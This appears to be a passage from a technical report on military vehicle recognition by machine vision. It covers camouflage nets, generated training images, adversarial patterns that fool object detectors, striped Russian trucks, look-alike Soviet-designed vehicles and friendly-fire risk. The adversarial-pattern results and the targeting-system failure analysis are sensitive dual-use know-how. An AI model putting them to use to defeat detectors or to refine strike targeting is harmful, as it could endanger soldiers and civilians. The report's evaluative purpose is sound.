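Part of the difference may come from which vehicles were in each group. The multispectral photographs show only the Fennek, M1A2, CV90 and Leopard 2, leaving out both howitzers, which resemble each other. The Fennek, the only one of the seven that is not a tracked vehicle with a turret and a gun barrel, is therefore one type in four instead of one in seven. Because mAP gives every type equal weight, an easy type raises the average more when there are fewer types. The 11-point gap between 75.4 and the score of 86.6 without camouflage is therefore only a rough estimate of how much multispectral nets lower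 the score.

The visible-light photographs are mostly close-ups from ground level, so the scores don't carry over directly to drones or thermal cameras. A drone several hundred meters away records far fewer pixels of each vehicle, and a net may then prevent the detector from finding the vehicle at all. In thermal images, the ranking could even reverse. Multispectral nets did the least harm in this test, but they are also designed for the infrared, where Stein and colleagues did not test them.

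The test is also small, with an average of about 17 photographs for each of its 18 combinations of vehicle type and covering. Stein and colleagues note that some combinations have too few. Six of the seven vehicle types are Western, so the scores give little guidance on how well the detector would recognize a netted T-72 or BMP-2.

### Training on generated camouflage

Van Woerden and colleagues, who covered photographs with grey bars, recommended adding realistic coverings to the training images. Stein and colleagues tested that idea with two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit 2509 and Flux.2 Dev. They gave each model written instructions to add foliage, netting or a multispectral cover to the clean training photographs without altering the vehicle underneath. For comparison, they drew plain black bars across the photographs. They then trained detectors on mixtures of clean and altered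 images and tested every detector on the same real camouflaged vehicles.

The table gives the mAP for each mixture. Unless it says otherwise, a quarter of the training images were altered.

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Ordinary nets | Multispectral nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
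| With Flux images | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With Qwen images | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With images from Qwen after fine-tuning | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| The same, but half of the images altered | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Each figure is the mean of three training runs, with a standard deviation mostly between 1 and 5 points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

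Training on the Qwen images raised the score on all camouflage by 13.1 points, to 69.9, without lowering the score on clean vehicles. Camouflage had lowered the detector's score by 29.8 points, so the Qwen images recovered a little under half of the loss. Black bars recovered 5.8 points, so some of the gain comes from training on partly hidden vehicles, and the rest probably comes from how realistic the added camouflage looks. A mixture of Qwen images and black bars also scored 69.9.

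The exception was multispectral nets, on which training with the Qwen images lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, although a drop of that size could be chance. Stein and colleagues think the image editors drew these nets badly because their training data included few of them, unlike branches and ordinary nets. To correct this, they fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images, each made up of a real photograph of a vehicle under a multispectral net and an edited copy with the net removed. When half of the detector's training images came from the fine-tuned model, the score on multispectral nets rose to 79.8, 4.4 points better than training on clean photographs alone. However, the score on all camouflage was 5 points lower than with the original Qwen images. The paper's abstract gives the 4.4-point gain but not this drop.

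Training on too many generated images can also make a detector worse. When Stein and colleagues trained a detector on Flux images alone, it scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on clean ones, because it had learned flaws that exist only in edited images. With Qwen images alone, it scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles, slightly worse than with no generated images. About one edited image in ten had an obvious fault, such as a gun barrel that was too large or missing, but removing these images made no consistent difference.

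The gain of 13.1 points may differ on new photographs. Stein and colleagues appear to have chosen the one-quarter share by comparing scores on the test photographs, which tends to inflate the chosen mixture's score. But they used clean photographs to decide which stage of training to keep, which may have lowered the scores of the camouflage-trained detectors. They also tested only one detector design. A supplier who says that a recognizer has trained on camouflage should state whether the images were real or generated, and should report the score on real camouflaged vehicles for each type of covering.

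### Small targets seen from a drone

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Fuzhou University in China, tested detectors on a view much closer to a drone operator's. They mounted a thermal camera, a polarization camera and a multispectral camera on a drone. The multispectral camera records 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light. The researchers collected 3,726 sets of simultaneous images of five kinds of camouflaged target: a metal tank, a plastic tank, a metal missile vehicle, a plastic missile vehicle and a jeep. The targets covered between 0.014% and 0.031% of the polarization images, or about 700 to 1,500 pixels, the area of a square 26 to 39 pixels wide.

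Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each camera. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5, a more lenient rule than the one Stein and colleagues used. By this measure, the thermal detector had an mAP of 73.1, the multispectral one 75.7 and the polarization one 77.2. The thermal detector found only 52% of the targets. In one example it missed a metal tank entirely, which Wang and colleagues attribute to metal emitting little infrared radiation and reflecting that of its surroundings. Most paints emit infrared well, so this explanation fits bare metal better than a painted tank.

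Combining the cameras raised the mAP to 82.7 and the share of targets found to 70%. The system accepted a target if at least two detectors agreed on it, or if one detected it with a confidence above 0.75.

The system missed three in ten targets, even though its detectors had trained on the same five kinds of target under camouflage. Wang and colleagues divided a single collection into training and test images, so the result is closer to a best case than to a test on unfamiliar nets. Because all the targets were camouflaged, the experiment also doesn't measure how much the camouflage reduced detection. Testers could measure this by flying the same drone over the same vehicles with and without nets, by day and by night, and with engines warm and cold.

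### Patterns designed against a particular model

An adversarial pattern is a design that a computer has optimized to make a particular recognition model err. Ordinary camouflage is meant to match its surroundings, and a person looking from a distance can judge how well it does so. An adversarial pattern exploits what that model learned from its training images, and it may be very conspicuous to people.

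A test is white-box if the pattern's designers had access to the model it is meant to defeat, and black-box if they did not. An army hiding its trucks from an enemy's software would normally not have access to that software unless it had captured or stolen it. Black-box results are therefore usually a better guide to what happens in war, while white-box results show the worst case for the model.

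Three recent papers tested patterns that cover most or all of a vehicle. All three measured whether detectors of civilian vehicles still found the vehicle, not whether they could tell one military type from another.

#### Results in digital tests

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, put a pattern on a car in a driving simulator. They designed the pattern against the detector YOLOv3 and tested it on five other detectors. They measured average precision over views from all sides, from ground level to 60 degrees above it.

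| Detector | Ordinary car | Car with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, the model the pattern was designed against | 90.2 | 2.2 |
| DETR | 97.6 | 6.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 14.6 |
| YOLOX | 95.3 | 22.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 | 28.1 |
| PVT | 90.4 | 28.3 |

The pattern degraded its intended model most, but it also badly degraded detectors that its designers had not used. Simulated fog, rain and darkness barely changed its effect on YOLOv3. But the simulated camera was never more than 15 meters from the car. At the range of a surveillance drone, much of a pattern's detail would blur into a few pixels.

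Some optimized patterns have little effect. Liang and colleagues also tested patterns from five earlier studies under the same conditions. The most effective reduced YOLOv3's average precision to 13.2, and the least effective left it at 86.8, almost as high as for the ordinary car. A careless tester could also mistake the detector's own weaknesses for an effect of the pattern. YOLOv3 scored only 45.3 on the ordinary car seen from 60 degrees above.

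*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes simulator tests in which adversarial patterns designed against one detection model kept some effect on similar networks but lost much of it on dissimilar ones. Most patterns also worked worse from the side than from the front, the rear or above. The tests counted a pattern as successful when the detector's confidence fell below 50%. A system that shows its operator every detection scored above 30% would still show some of those vehicles, so the success rate isn't the share of vehicles that such a system would miss.

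Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, edited real photographs instead of using a simulator for *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They altered the vehicles to resemble their surroundings and to lower the detector's score. One set of photographs showed cars in New Zealand from directly above. The other set was taken from ground level and also included boats and aircraft.

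The two detectors that Fang and colleagues designed the changes to fool had an average precision between 85.6 and 98.3 on the original photographs and between 11.1 and 27.5 on the altered ones. Detectors that a given set of changes was not designed to fool scored between 11.4 and 40.0. The team also asked vision-language models whether a vehicle was present. On the aerial photographs, the share of correct answers fell from 96.3% to about 11%.

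These scores overstate what a painted vehicle could achieve, because Fang and colleagues edited each photograph separately, whereas a real truck has the same paint from every angle and in every place. They acknowledge this limitation and add that their method doesn't model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape or surface material. They also asked people to compare their images with those from two other methods. Most thought theirs matched the surroundings best, but the comparison did not measure whether anyone failed to notice the vehicle.

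#### Results in physical trials

Physical trials are fewer and smaller than simulated ones. Liang and colleagues printed their pattern onto 1:24 scale models of a car and photographed them from several angles and distances. The pattern still lowered the detector's scores, but less than in the simulator. As in the simulator, it was weakest from low angles, where visible tires helped the detector recognize the car. Detection worsened at longer distances, but Liang and colleagues think this is probably because the detector itself performs worse on small objects.

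Fang and colleagues projected the altered images onto 3D-printed models attached to a white board, then photographed them with a smartphone. The detector's confidence was clearly lower than for the unaltered models. This is weaker evidence than a trial with printed surfaces, because a projected image supplies its own light while the look of paint depends on the light falling on it.

Neither trial used a full-size vehicle. On a real truck, mud, glare and faded paint would change the colors, and a drone would photograph it from much farther away. The trials are reasonable evidence that patterns can transfer to physical objects, but the size of the effect on a military vehicle seen from a drone remains unknown.

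#### Including patterns in an acceptance test

A claim that a recognizer resists adversarial patterns means little unless the supplier names the model the patterns were designed against. In the simulator results, the same pattern left YOLOv3 with a score of 2.2 and PVT with 28.3. A supplier whose product uses PVT could report the 28.3 and make the product look much more robust than it would be against a pattern made specifically for it.

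The supplier has access to the recognizer, so it can arrange a white-box test, which uses patterns optimized against that recognizer, and keep the results separate from those for other patterns. A buyer without that access can still test with published patterns designed against other models. Both tests need photographs of the same vehicle in its ordinary paint and in a conspicuous pattern that nobody optimized. Without the unoptimized pattern, a tester can't tell whether the optimized one exploited a weakness in the model or whether any unusual paint would have had the same effect.

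### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

In June 2026, photographs on Russian and Ukrainian Telegram channels showed Russian supply trucks painted in black and white stripes. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* identifies them as Ural and KAMAZ trucks, with stripes across the body panels, wheels and tires. RFE/RL later reported a truck with a swirling pattern instead. At the time, Ukraine was attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometers behind the front, partly with the US-made Hornet drone, whose claimed autonomy is disputed. Many reports interpreted the paint as an attempt to confuse software on such drones, but none quotes a Russian official or soldier explaining it.

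The stripes recall the "dazzle" paint that Allied navies used during the First World War. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to make it harder for submarine commanders to judge a ship's range and course. Ukrainian analysts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* object that dazzle paint was meant to mislead optical rangefinders, worked only for large ships at long distances, and makes practically no sense against machine vision. The naval precedent is therefore poor evidence that the stripes work on trucks, but they could still disturb a network by being unlike anything in its training images.

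Two specialists made this argument to RFE/RL. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said that patterns missing from the training data "would certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector". Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint makes trucks look different from the classifier's training images. In his view, a person would easily see through the disguise, but developers would need thousands of new images to retrain the software, and the crews could then change the paint again.

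Both statements are predictions based on how such networks learn. Neither man reported a test, and the published experiments are consistent with either a large or a small effect. In the TNO test, multispectral nets changed a vehicle's surface but not its shape, and they lowered the detector's mAP by about 11 points, much less than foliage did. Stripes also leave the shape unchanged, which suggests a modest effect, but they have much stronger contrast than a camouflage net and create new edges across the body of the truck. In the simulator tests, even patterns optimized against YOLOv3 ranged from having almost no effect to severely reducing detection, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone optimized the stripes.

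De Cubber also explained why developers might not want software that ignores a vehicle's paint. Software that has learned to recognize military buses, he told RFE/RL, should not start detecting school buses. Civilian and military trucks share many of the roads where Ukraine's drones hunt. Green paint and the letter "Z", a symbol of Russia's invasion, may help software tell them apart. Software that relies on these cues might still recognize a striped military truck as a truck, but not as a military one. Flagging every truck to fix this would endanger civilian drivers.

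Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes the Ukrainian publication Defence Express as saying that the stripes would probably have little effect on a human operator, who might not notice them through a thermal camera. Analysts cited by Business Standard say the paint could make trucks easier for people to spot, especially in open terrain. So even if the stripes defeated the software, they could put a truck at greater risk when a person is watching the video.

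A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative that supports defense technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too". He declined to comment on the specifics and said that a human always authorizes a strike. His answer does not show whether the stripes caused trouble that developers then fixed or never caused any.

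None of these reports contains evidence that the paint worked. Vesti.bg cites the monitoring group Tochnyi's count of 130 geolocated strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but that was the month before the stripes were reported, and the count doesn't separate vehicles by paint. Later strike videos would not settle the question either. A video of a drone hitting a striped truck would show only that some person or program found it, and if a drone's software ignored a striped truck, probably no video would be published.

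An older example, the tires seen on the wings of Russian aircraft in 2023, comes closer to confirmation. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty identifying a plane with tires on its wings. Her work with military AI gives her remark more weight than outside speculation, but RFE/RL's account of it includes no figures. Tires also cover part of an aircraft's shape, while paint does not.

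Drone logs could show whether the recognizer detected striped trucks as often as green ones on the same roads, but only Ukraine and its suppliers have them. An outside tester could get a useful answer by photographing one truck in green, plain white and stripes, from the same positions at drone height, with both a daylight and a thermal camera. The white version matters because losing the green paint might cause recognition errors even without stripes. As with cages, the test should also include a civilian truck with the same stripes, in case a retrained recognizer now treats stripes as the mark of a Russian military vehicle.

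## Telling near-identical Soviet-designed vehicles and their owners apart

Ukraine and Russia both inherited vehicles from the Soviet army in 1991 and still fight with many of the same models. A recognizer that works despite cages, nets and paint can therefore identify a tank's model correctly without showing which side owns it. Some of these vehicles also look so alike that even the model is uncertain.

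### Vehicles that both armies use

Russia and Ukraine both field T-72 and T-80 tanks, BMP-1 and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, BTR-70 and BTR-80 wheeled troop carriers, MT-LB tracked carriers, 2S1 and 2S3 self-propelled guns, and Ural and KAMAZ trucks. The T-64, a tank built in Kharkiv, serves mainly with Ukraine, but Russian-backed units have used it too. Since 2022, Poland, the Czech Republic and other countries have given Ukraine hundreds of T-72s.

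A trained observer tells these vehicles apart by a few details, most of them on the sides or the turret.

| Look-alikes | Main visible differences | From directly above | Under a cage, skirt or shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-64, T-72, T-80 | T-64 has small road wheels, T-72 large ones close together, T-80 unevenly spaced ones; the T-72's exhaust is on the left side, the others' at the rear | Wheels out of sight; turret fittings and engine deck remain | Skirts hide the wheels; a roof hides the turret and engine deck |
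| BMP-1, BMP-2 | BMP-1 has a small turret with a short, thick gun; BMP-2 a wider turret with a long, thin cannon | Turret width; four rear roof hatches on the BMP-1, two on the BMP-2 | A roof hides the turret and hatches |
| BTR-70, BTR-80 | Small side door on the BTR-70, larger two-part door on the BTR-80 | Door out of sight | Side screens hide the door |
| 2S1, 2S3 | 2S1 has seven road wheels a side, 2S3 six; the 2S3 is larger and its barrel reaches well past the hull | Size and barrel length | Barrel may stay visible |
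| Ural, KAMAZ trucks | Ural has an engine hood in front of the cab, KAMAZ a flat front | Hood visible | A net over the cab hides the hood |

Few of these details are visible at drone resolution. In the drone tests at Fuzhou University, a target covered roughly 700 to 1,500 pixels. A BMP is about 6.7 meters long and 2.9 meters wide, so if it fills 1,000 pixels from above, each pixel covers a square about 14 centimeters wide. The BMP-2's cannon barrel is thinner than that. It may still show as a faint line, but compression or blur can easily remove it. A thermal camera may show some differences, because a running T-72's exhaust heats one side of the hull and a T-80's heats the rear.

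Size is a weak cue unless the software knows the drone's height and zoom. In *Vehicle Re-identification in Aerial Imagery* (2019), a network classifying cars seen from above most often confused hatchbacks with SUVs, which look similar from that angle when their true size is hard to estimate. Software could confuse the 2S1 and 2S3 in the same way.

Written descriptions don't always distinguish these vehicles either, which matters for models that match images to text. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* pairs radar images with captions that describe both the T-62 and the T-72 as "a tracked medium main battle tank". The BTR-60 and BTR-70 also share a description. Only the names differ, so a model has to have learned what the vehicle with each name looks like.

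### Type, version and side

A vehicle's type is its basic model, such as T-72. Its version is the specific variant, such as the T-72B3, a Russian upgrade with a newer sight and added armor. Its side is the army using it now. A caption such as "Russian T-72" combines type and side as if one determined the other.

If one in five T-72s in an area is friendly, a user who treats every T-72 as hostile will be wrong about 20 of every 100, even if the recognizer identifies the type correctly every time. Better type recognition can't reduce this error, because both sides' tanks are T-72s. The error rate also varies by location. Near a friendly repair yard, nearly all the T-72s may be friendly, and the user would then be wrong about almost all of them.

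A vehicle's type can still be evidence of which side it belongs to. If 95 of every 100 T-64s in an area are Ukrainian, a T-64 seen there is probably Ukrainian. But that figure comes from knowledge of the two armies, which training photographs don't contain, and it goes out of date as units move.

A tank's version is usually stronger evidence of its owner than its basic type. The T-72B3 is a Russian upgrade, and the T-72AMT is a Ukrainian one. Captured vehicles weaken this link, because they keep the outline and fittings of their old version, and a cage welded on by the new crew may hide both. Ukraine captured hundreds of Russian tanks in 2022 and put many of them into service, and Russian units have used captured Ukrainian vehicles. Outside observers could not agree even on the type of the "Scorpion", a shell-covered vehicle reported to be a captured tank.

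A vehicle's version is also harder to recognize than its type. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) treats eight individual T-72s in the MSTAR radar set as separate classes, each with just under 300 training images and about 274 test images, and describes them as "almost indistinguishable". A network could score well on such a test by learning the ground around each tank, as Shaya's did when the vehicles were blanked out, so a high score would not prove that it can recognize a version.

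Training on only one version of a vehicle can also cause a network to misidentify its type. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) repeats an earlier experiment in which a network scored about 95% on the ten MSTAR types, but keeps only one variant each of the BMP-2 and the T-72 in the training data. On the other variants, the network averaged about 68% for the BMP-2 and 72% for the T-72. These two averages are the published scores of the paper's own method minus its published gains. Better networks have scored above 97% on similar tests with unfamiliar BMP-2s and T-72s. The gap is wide enough that a supplier should show results for each version its customer expects to meet.

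### Measured confusions between similar types

A test can measure confusion only between the vehicle types it contains, and the common image sets leave out the most important pairs. One of these is the 2006 DSIAC set from the US Defense Systems Information Analysis Center. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) lists its contents and notes that successive video frames are almost identical. Another is the set of 15 vehicle types that Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues used at TNO in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026).

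| Image set | Soviet- or Russian-designed types | Look-alikes it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, radar | T-62, T-72, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70, 2S1, ZSU-23-4, ZIL-131 truck | T-64/T-72/T-80, BMP-1/BMP-2, BTR-70/BTR-80, 2S1/2S3 |
| TNO, 18 types, photographs | T-62, T-72, T-90, BMP-1, BTR-80, BRDM-2, 2S1, 2S3, 2S19 | T-64/T-72/T-80, BMP-1/BMP-2, BTR-70/BTR-80, trucks |
| TNO, 15 types, photographs | T-90, BTR-80, BRDM-2, 2S19 | All the pairs in the previous table |
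| DSIAC, includes infrared | T-72, BMP-2, BTR-70, BRDM-2, 2S3, ZSU-23-4, MT-LB | All the pairs in the previous table |

None of the four contains a T-64 or a T-80, so a perfect score on all of them would not show that a recognizer can tell either from a T-72. A recognizer whose list of known types lacks the T-64 would have to treat it as unknown, which is especially hard because it looks so much like a listed type.

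#### T-62 against T-72

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published measurement of look-alike tanks. The team, from the French company Scalian DS and the French defense ministry, trained networks only on simulated radar images. For each MSTAR vehicle type, they took one ordinary 3D model from the internet, did not adjust it to match the test vehicles, and simulated its radar image at half-degree steps around the full circle. They tested the networks on the real MSTAR images, including the BMP-2 and T-72 variants.

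With two simulators combined, the networks identified 87.91% of the images correctly. The bulldozer, which looks like nothing else in the set, scored 99%. The T-62 scored 81.7% and the T-72 scored 76.1%, the lowest of the ten classes. The networks misidentified 20.4% of the T-72 images as T-62s, which accounts for most of the T-72 errors.

Camus and colleagues point out that the T-62 and T-72 have similar dimensions. Treating both as "main battle tanks" raises overall accuracy to 92.14%. The gain is larger for images of the T-72 alone, from 76.1% to 96.5%. The networks' answers are the same, but labeling a T-72 as a T-62 now counts as correct. The merged score therefore doesn't show that the networks mislabeled about one T-72 in five.

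Training on real images of the test vehicles produces far fewer confusions. A network in *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) scored 97.75% on MSTAR, and above 95.9% on each of the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70. It did worst on the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle, mistaking 5.32% of its images for a BTR-70. Camus and colleagues' result is a more useful guide for an army that wants to recognize a tank it has never measured with its own radar, because they were in the same position.

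Classifiers sometimes confuse vehicles that look quite different to people. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) contains confusion tables for five classifiers that chose among the BMP-2, BTR-70, BRDM-2 and T-72. In one of its harder tests, the classifiers identified 68% to 79% of the T-72 images correctly. They labeled 9% to 16% as a BMP-2, which is also a tracked vehicle with a turret, and 6% to 13% as a BRDM-2, a small wheeled scout car. A tester who checks only for confusion between vehicles that look alike to people would miss errors like the second kind.

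#### Look-alikes in photographs and at long range

A model can have high overall accuracy on photographs and still be unable to tell similar tanks apart. The best model that van Woerden and colleagues tested named 88.5% of the clean photographs correctly across 18 types. If each type had the same number of test images, a model could reach that figure by naming 15 types perfectly and getting only 31% right on the T-62, T-72 and T-90, about what it would get by guessing among the three. The real distribution of errors is probably less extreme, but ruling this case out requires the accuracy for each type.

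Even broad classes of military vehicle are hard to separate in video frames from Ukraine. Alblas and colleagues found that a CLIP-type model mostly placed photographs of the same dog breed close together in its internal representation, but did not consistently do this for frames of the same class of military vehicle. If the model barely separates trucks from self-propelled guns in such footage, it is unlikely to separate two self-propelled guns such as the 2S1 and 2S3.

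Distance makes the problem worse. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a detector to find each vehicle and a large vision-language model to name it. On the DSIAC images, GPT-4o, given a list of possible names and told to reason from the vehicle's features, scored 73.6% at 1 kilometer, 73.5% at 2 kilometers and 36.4% at 3 to 5 kilometers. Newer models may do better. The weakest models' scores suggest that something besides recognition affected the results. CLIP scored 1.4% at the longest range, while guessing among nine answers would give about 11%.

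When the models had no list to choose from, Ranasinghe and colleagues scored them by matching the word a model used most often for each vehicle type to the true label. If a model called most T-72s and most BMP-2s "tank", this rule could count "tank" as right for both, and the results would not show that the two types had been merged. One model in the study did call a personnel carrier in a thermal image a tank, and corrected itself only when asked to describe the vehicle's features first.

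### Cues to a vehicle's side

Since type and version can't settle the side, armies rely on other cues. Each can fail in several ways.

| Cue | How it gets lost | How the enemy can copy or acquire it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted letters, crosses or bands | Mud, snow, nets, distance; paint may not show in a thermal image | By painting the same mark | Units adopt new marks for new operations |
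| Location | Jamming corrupts the drone's own position | By moving behind the lines | The front moves and maps fall behind |
| Direction of travel | The vehicle is parked | By driving the expected way | Retreat, evacuation and supply reverse it |
| Radio identification | No transponder, a broken one, or jamming | By capturing working equipment | Codes expire |
| Shared map of friendly units | A unit loses its connection or doesn't report | By capturing a terminal | Positions go stale within minutes |

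Russian forces painted the letters Z, V and O on their vehicles in 2022. Ukrainian vehicles carried white crosses in the Kharkiv counteroffensive that September, and triangles when they entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Few Ukrainian vehicles in Kursk carried crosses, so a network that had learned to associate the cross with Ukraine could not have relied on it there. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking under the enemy's insignia, but it is debatable whether a painted letter counts. The rule also doesn't help software decide whether a particular mark is genuine.

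A mark can help in the earlier example of 100 T-72s, 20 of them friendly. If every friendly tank has a white band and the recognizer detects 15 of the 20 bands, 5 of the 85 tanks without a detected band are friendly. Treating those 85 tanks as hostile is wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 20% if all 100 are treated as hostile. If the enemy paints the band on ten of its own tanks and the recognizer detects all ten, 10 of the 25 tanks with a detected band are hostile. If friendly crews switch to a new mark and the software still detects only the old band, the error returns to 20%.

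In radio identification, an interrogator sends a coded signal and a transponder on a friendly vehicle returns a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the vehicle is friendly. Many ground vehicles carry no transponder, and jamming can block the signal, so a missing reply is only weak evidence that a vehicle is hostile. Testers should therefore check how a system handles a missing reply, and reject any design that treats it as proof that the vehicle is hostile.

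Ukraine also uses Delta, an online battle-management system that shows positions on a shared map. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Ukrainian authorities increasingly require drones and reconnaissance systems to connect to such platforms. A recognizer could compare a detected tank's location with the positions of friendly vehicles on the map, but the comparison depends on how recently and accurately the tank's crew reported its position.

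People still made most of these judgments in 2025. That June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that drones with machine vision could lock on to a target but not independently distinguish targets. With lock-on, the pilot decides whose vehicle it is before the software takes over, and can use context that a cropped image leaves out, such as where the vehicle came from.

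### Reported misidentifications in Ukraine

The best-sourced reports of mistaken identity concern drones. Ukrainian soldiers told Business Insider that they sometimes shoot down their own side's drones, jam them or cut their fiber-optic cables because they can't tell whose they are, according to a summary by UNIAN. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, but thought shooting at a drone less than 100 meters away might still be the better choice. Operators reduce the risk by telling neighboring units when a drone will pass and where it will come from. Delta also has a layer for tracking Ukrainian drones. These soldiers often know they can't identify the drone and attack it anyway, so better recognition would solve only part of the problem.

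The same summary reports that DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of small ground robots, acknowledged some friendly-fire mistakes involving its machines but did not believe that soldiers fired on them deliberately out of confusion.

A Ukrainian Telegram channel claimed that a Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter during a Ukrainian drone attack in October 2026 (Taradiuk, 2026, *Russian Mi-8 helicopter reportedly shot down in friendly-fire incident over Voronezh Oblast*). Both countries fly the Mi-8, so a pilot or radar operator who correctly identified the helicopter's type would still not have known which side it belonged to.

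The reported case that comes closest to involving a ground vehicle used by both sides has much weaker evidence. The Russian site Lenta.ru, in *Украинский БПЛА ударил по своим сослуживцам* (2026), relayed a claim by the pro-Russian military commentator Andrei Marochko that a Ukrainian drone had destroyed a Ukrainian pickup carrying wounded soldiers. He argued that the strike could not have been an error because the truck had Ukrainian markings. But the markings don't rule out an error, since the operator may not have seen or trusted them. The article offers no independent confirmation of the strike.

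*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. The drone attacked civilians rather than Russian troops, so the case is not evidence of confusion between the two armies. But readable software could show which classes the recognizer had and whether any of them specified which side a target belonged to, which strike videos can't show.

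Drone makers often argue that their software distinguishes friendly forces and civilians well, but a specialist told RFE/RL that anecdotal information from the United States and the war in Ukraine shows it doesn't always do so. A short search found no independently confirmed case of a recognizer mistaking a friendly tank for an enemy one. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes don't happen, because neither army has much reason to publish them and outside observers would rarely know whether software or a person was responsible.

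### Coarse and fine classes

Developers can avoid many confusions by using coarse classes such as "tank" or "armored vehicle", because the system then assigns fewer labels that its images can't support. Coarse classes may be enough for counting vehicles or following a column, and they need less data. Fokkinga and colleagues had 959 photographs of 15 vehicle types and wanted to add generated ones. Their image generator could draw a generic four-wheeled reconnaissance vehicle but not reliably a particular type, so they had to adapt it separately to each of the 15.

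An analyst can conclude more about a unit from knowing that it has received T-80s than from knowing only that it has tanks. A vehicle's type is also one of the better clues to which side it belongs to, and a recognizer that can't tell a Leopard 2 from a T-90 loses that clue. But a precise name can be mistaken for proof of ownership, especially when a screen displays "T-72B3" in red.

| Level | Example | What a good score can hide |
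|---|---|---|
| Any vehicle | "Vehicle" | Civilian cars counted together with tanks |
| Role | "Tank", "artillery", "truck" | A T-72 mistaken for a T-62, or a Leopard 2 for a T-90 |
| Type | "T-72" | Failure on one version; both sides' tanks under one name |
| Version | "T-72B3" | Captured vehicles; results that rest on one or two tanks |

Scoring by vehicle group can hide errors. Fokkinga and colleagues list the CV90, a Swedish infantry fighting vehicle that carries soldiers, under "battle tank" together with the Leopard, M1 and T-90. In a test scored by those groups, calling a CV90 a T-90 would count as correct. Some image sets have only broad labels. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) describes *KIIT-MiTA*, a public collection of 1,700 drone images with more than 4,100 labeled objects in classes such as "Tank" and "Artillery".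 A score on it doesn't measure how well a model tells similar tanks apart.

A tester should therefore label each test vehicle as precisely as the evidence allows, with separate entries for type, version and side, and enter "not known" for any that the photograph doesn't establish. The tester can calculate coarse scores from these labels later, but can't recover fine scores from coarse ones. The tester should also decide which vehicles to group together before seeing the results, because merging a pair that the recognizer confused will always raise the score, as it did for the T-62 and T-72.

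The report should contain the full confusion table, with one row for each true type, and the score for every grouping the supplier quotes. If the product also shows which side a vehicle belongs to, that output needs its own test on vehicles of the same type from both armies, including captured vehicles and some with no visible markings. The testers should state how they knew each vehicle's true side, because a label copied from a social media caption may repeat the mistake the test is meant to find.

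## Telling destroyed, damaged and abandoned vehicles from working ones

A recognizer can correctly identify a tank's type, version and side but leave its user unsure whether the tank can fight. Battlefields accumulate vehicles that have burned, lost a track or lost their crews. Sharper images help distinguish these from working vehicles, but some of the differences don't show in any single image.

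### Six states and the evidence for each

| State | Meaning | What one daylight image shows | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Drives and does its job, with a crew | An intact vehicle, which could equally be abandoned | Movement under its own power, a warm engine, fresh tracks behind it |
| Damaged but mobile | Still drives, but has lost equipment or protection | Holes, bent cages, missing panels | Movement after the damage occurred |
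| Immobilized | Cannot drive; the crew may still be inside and able to fire | A thrown track or missing wheels, but no sign of a failed engine | The same position in later images; a turret that still turns |
| Abandoned | The crew has left; the vehicle may still run | Open hatches at most | Video of the crew leaving; an engine that cools and stays cold |
| Burned out | Fire has destroyed the inside | Bare, scorched or rusty metal, often with the turret blown off | Usually unnecessary, unless a net or shell hides the hull |
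| Dismantled | People have removed parts | No gun, turret or wheels | Earlier images; movement would mean a conversion instead |

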